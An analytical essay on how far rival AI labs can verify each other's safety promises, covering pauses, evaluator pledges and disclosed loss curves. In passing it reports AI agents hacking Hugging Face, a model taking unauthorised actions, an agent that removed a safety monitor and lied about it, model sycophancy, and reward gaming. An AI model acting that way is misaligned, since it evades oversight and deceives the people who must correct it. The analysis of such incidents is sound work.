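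In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment, its programme for controlling AI much smarter than people. Outsiders had almost no way to check this. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the programme, resigned and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. None of this settled whether OpenAI had broken its promise, which still had three years to run. Leike joined Anthropic that May. Employees who change companies may be a rival's best source on a claim like this, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can say.

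Unwritten promises are even harder to judge. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from Dario Amodei that the company had committed not to push the frontier meaningfully forward with a product launch. Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and said the model beat competitors' models on many tests, nobody had a written commitment to check the release against.

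Google faced a more specific accusation in August 2025, when 60 British politicians said it had broken a promise made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their most capable models, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google took about three weeks to publish even a short safety report. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It had earlier called the first version an experimental release, so the two sides partly disagreed about what counted as a release. A competitor could check when the report was published, but not how rigorous the tests had been.

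### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests in simulations. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong.

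These results were unusually easy to check, because each company owned the models its rival had tested and could repeat the work. They were also credible because each company published something unflattering about itself. Anthropic, for instance, had little to gain by praising o3. But the exercise worked because the companies had access to each other's models, so it is weak evidence of whether either would have believed the other without testing. OpenAI said GPT-5, which it released that August, did better on sycophancy and harmful requests. It had been working on both problems anyway, so the improvement can't be credited to Anthropic's tests.

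On 1 August of the same summer, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products with them. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was industry standard, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for safety tests. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint exercise.

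Anthropic could see OpenAI's queries in its own logs, so it did not have to rely on anyone else to know how much OpenAI used Claude. It could not see the purpose of the queries. The episode suggests that two developers can continue a narrow safety exchange while accusing each other of cheating elsewhere, provided that they can keep the exchange separate from the dispute.

### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

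Several developers have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

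Anthropic's policy of October 2024 went further than OpenAI's in one respect. It let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was merely on track to reach a dangerous capability without adequate protection. Unlike a release, a competitor's plans and internal progress are not public, so Anthropic might have had to act on a guess. Such a clause also gives a rival that wants Anthropic to stay careful a reason to describe its own safeguards as excellent, whether or not they are.

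In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that no longer committed it to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is one of the clearest cases of a developer changing a commitment because of its rivals, and the change weakened the commitment. Anthropic was responding to progress it could see in released models, so it didn't have to believe anything its rivals said.

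That month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, and the group said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misbehaviour that this rating required. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Competitors could read the framework, but the evidence that the model lacked this ability came from OpenAI's own tests.

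### Pauses that rivals heard about too late

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reported that by 18 August, OpenAI had described responding with a two-week pause in training and additional security controls. Hugging Face and METR could confirm parts of OpenAI's account of the hack, but nobody outside OpenAI could easily confirm the pause.

Two weeks later, Anthropic said that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that it was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents of its own, reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic had enough reason to stop even if it had dismissed everything OpenAI said, so the pause doesn't show that it believed OpenAI.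 OpenAI's experience may have made Anthropic take its own incidents more seriously, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Both companies also disclosed their pauses late. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm benefits from stopping only once its rival notices and stops too. Anthropic could not have matched OpenAI's two-week pause in July or early August if it learned about the pause in mid-August. Revealing a pause afterwards can still improve a developer's reputation, but it can't lead to a joint pause.

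OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September, a fault in the network filters let one of its internal models connect to the internet during training. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). It later admitted that the pause had made it less competitive. Two days into the pause, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched models cheaper than their earlier ones. Customers would have seen no sign of the pause, since a company can keep selling models while training is stopped.

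In October OpenAI also admitted that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Rivals would probably never have learned of this otherwise, because such an event leaves traces only in the company's own systems. That makes the admission better evidence of candour than the Hugging Face disclosures.

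### The call to slow down and the talks that followed

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, he promised rivals that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did. He claimed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also asked other developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.

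The pledge was the easiest to check, and METR could confirm that Anthropic began to fulfil it within weeks. thezvi complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect.

The claim about faster progress was about Anthropic's internal work. Anthropic tried to support it that month with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported how much of the company's research AI was doing, how well the company oversaw its AI agents and how it divided its computing power. Outsiders lacked this last figure for OpenAI when it promised its 20%. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would monitor such measurements.

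METR examined Anthropic in October and published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the change was due to AI itself, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is the best example in the record of a statement that rivals could not check when they heard it but an outsider later supported.

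The support was weaker than it looks, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. A rival therefore had to trust METR's reading of material it could not see. It might also take the news as a reason to hurry, because "twice as fast" describes a competitive threat as well as a safety risk.

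Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Altman endorsed the request and matched the pledge, he added that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. If that is true, Amodei's essay did not change OpenAI's mind, although it may have brought the announcement forward. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. A rival should find that less reassuring than a promise to slow research, because a company that keeps improving models it doesn't release is doing what the secret racer does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

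OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said little about what they told each other in their private talks. The known result is their plan for a standards body that would apply the same rules to all of them, so they would need to trust each other less than if they relied on private promises.

Government pressure could also explain much of what the companies did that autumn. Altman said developers agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish standards and best practices for safety. Amodei wrote that the Accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A company that adopted such steps afterward may have been following the White House more than Anthropic.

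### A delay that outsiders could not date

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and similar teams, that more than 100 others were following, and that smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

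Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, Anthropic would lose half its lead.

Rivals did not know the original start date, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that they would not see the new run begin either. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety rather than capability work. The post nevertheless gives the best reason to believe that Anthropic postponed something. In its prospectus of 26 October, filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already listed among its business risks that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft. A rival could give the October statement more weight than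 the November one because a false prospectus carries penalties, even though both seem to describe the same delay.

The announcement does not seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, though this does not show that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the close, which forces some funds to buy. Investors had also known about the delay for a month. In the meantime, Anthropic had kept its products on schedule, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the shares began trading.

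A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but did not announce a matching delay. Infobae observes that they set no number, deadline or referee for the limits, and that they wanted a common standard so that cautious companies would not be disadvantaged. OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid slowing down alone. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown since September and was running almost 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm the figures, but said that its billings to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Days after proposing limits, Brockman told employees that revenue was now the company's "north star", according to Bloomberg, which would not reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down.

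### OpenAI's perplexity figures and Anthropic's reply

The most detailed exchange between the two companies began on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that developers normally guard closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

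Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A lower number is better. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss when they measure it on a model that has finished only the first stage of training. The table gives OpenAI's figures as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them. The third column converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

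| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify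 it.

A rival could not check the figures either, because nobody else has the unfinished models or the code they were tested on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI used a sample of its own internal code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI admitted the sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the measurement method might explain the shape of the curve.

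Even honest figures from two companies are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If the first company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.90. If the second's splits it into 1,200, its model's log-perplexity is 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference looks as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the model that answered open mathematical questions. Companies could remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and remove another by testing on the same text. A third party would have to keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it.

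Anthropic replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote on 4 December that he was "responding in kind" and published Anthropic's own loss curve. It ran from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model in the comparison. This gap also matters for judging the training delay, because a company that already has a much stronger internal model gives up less by postponing the next one than its released products would suggest.

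Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to using loss alone as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* both report the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
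| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. This is because reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, can make a model much more capable with almost no change in its loss. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would be easier to game and might lead developers to use more reinforcement learning. If the tasks in that stage are flawed, a model can learn to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

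Kaplan preferred a combination of measures. Developers would use a capability index for finished models, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. He also favoured a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

Pachocki had already listed several of these weaknesses, including that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and had proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. So the two companies disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Neither gave the other a way to check the numbers, though Kaplan's auditors would provide one.

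Kaplan's argument assumes that OpenAI's loss figures are accurate, so Anthropic in some sense believed a rival's unverifiable statement. It risked very little by doing so, because it could score OpenAI's public models itself and had seen the same pattern in its own models. If OpenAI had misstated a loss by a few hundredths, Anthropic would only have lost a debating point. It would have risked more by slowing its own training because of those figures, which it did not do.

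The exchange is still the clearest case of one developer's disclosure prompting another's. Kaplan explained it as reciprocity. Public pressure probably helped too, because OpenAI's admirers had quickly compared the two companies' disclosures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Either way, Anthropic only had to see that OpenAI had published something, and could respond without being sure that the figures were true.

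### What made rivals follow each other

Amodei thinks competitors copy good practices because of outside pressure, which can work whether or not they trust Anthropic. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of how much recruits care.

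This kind of pressure gives a rival a reason to appear at least as careful as Anthropic, even if the rival thinks Anthropic is bluffing. It does little for safety work that outsiders can't see.

OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators comes closest to a counterexample. Altman promised it within hours of Amodei's essay, before Anthropic had acted on its own pledge. But he said he liked the idea, and OpenAI would not have lost much if Anthropic had backed out. By the time OpenAI named its assessors in November, METR was already working inside Anthropic and had published a report, so OpenAI no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word.

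Anthropic gave its own security and alignment as the reasons for its November training delay, and Amodei presented the delay as something the company was doing alone. The decision could also have rested on trust, since it came after rival leaders had endorsed pacing and Anthropic might have expected them to respond in kind. The companies that exchange reports of model copying through the Frontier Model Forum do act on what rivals tell them, but they can check those reports by looking for the same pattern in their own logs.

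No public case clearly shows a developer slowing down or adding a safeguard because it believed a rival's claim that it could not check. The public record is a poor place to look for one, because much of what the companies tell each other is private and their serious talks were only a few months old in December 2026. The companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. If one said it had delayed a model because of a competitor's promise, it would give the subscribers who are suing some of the evidence they need.
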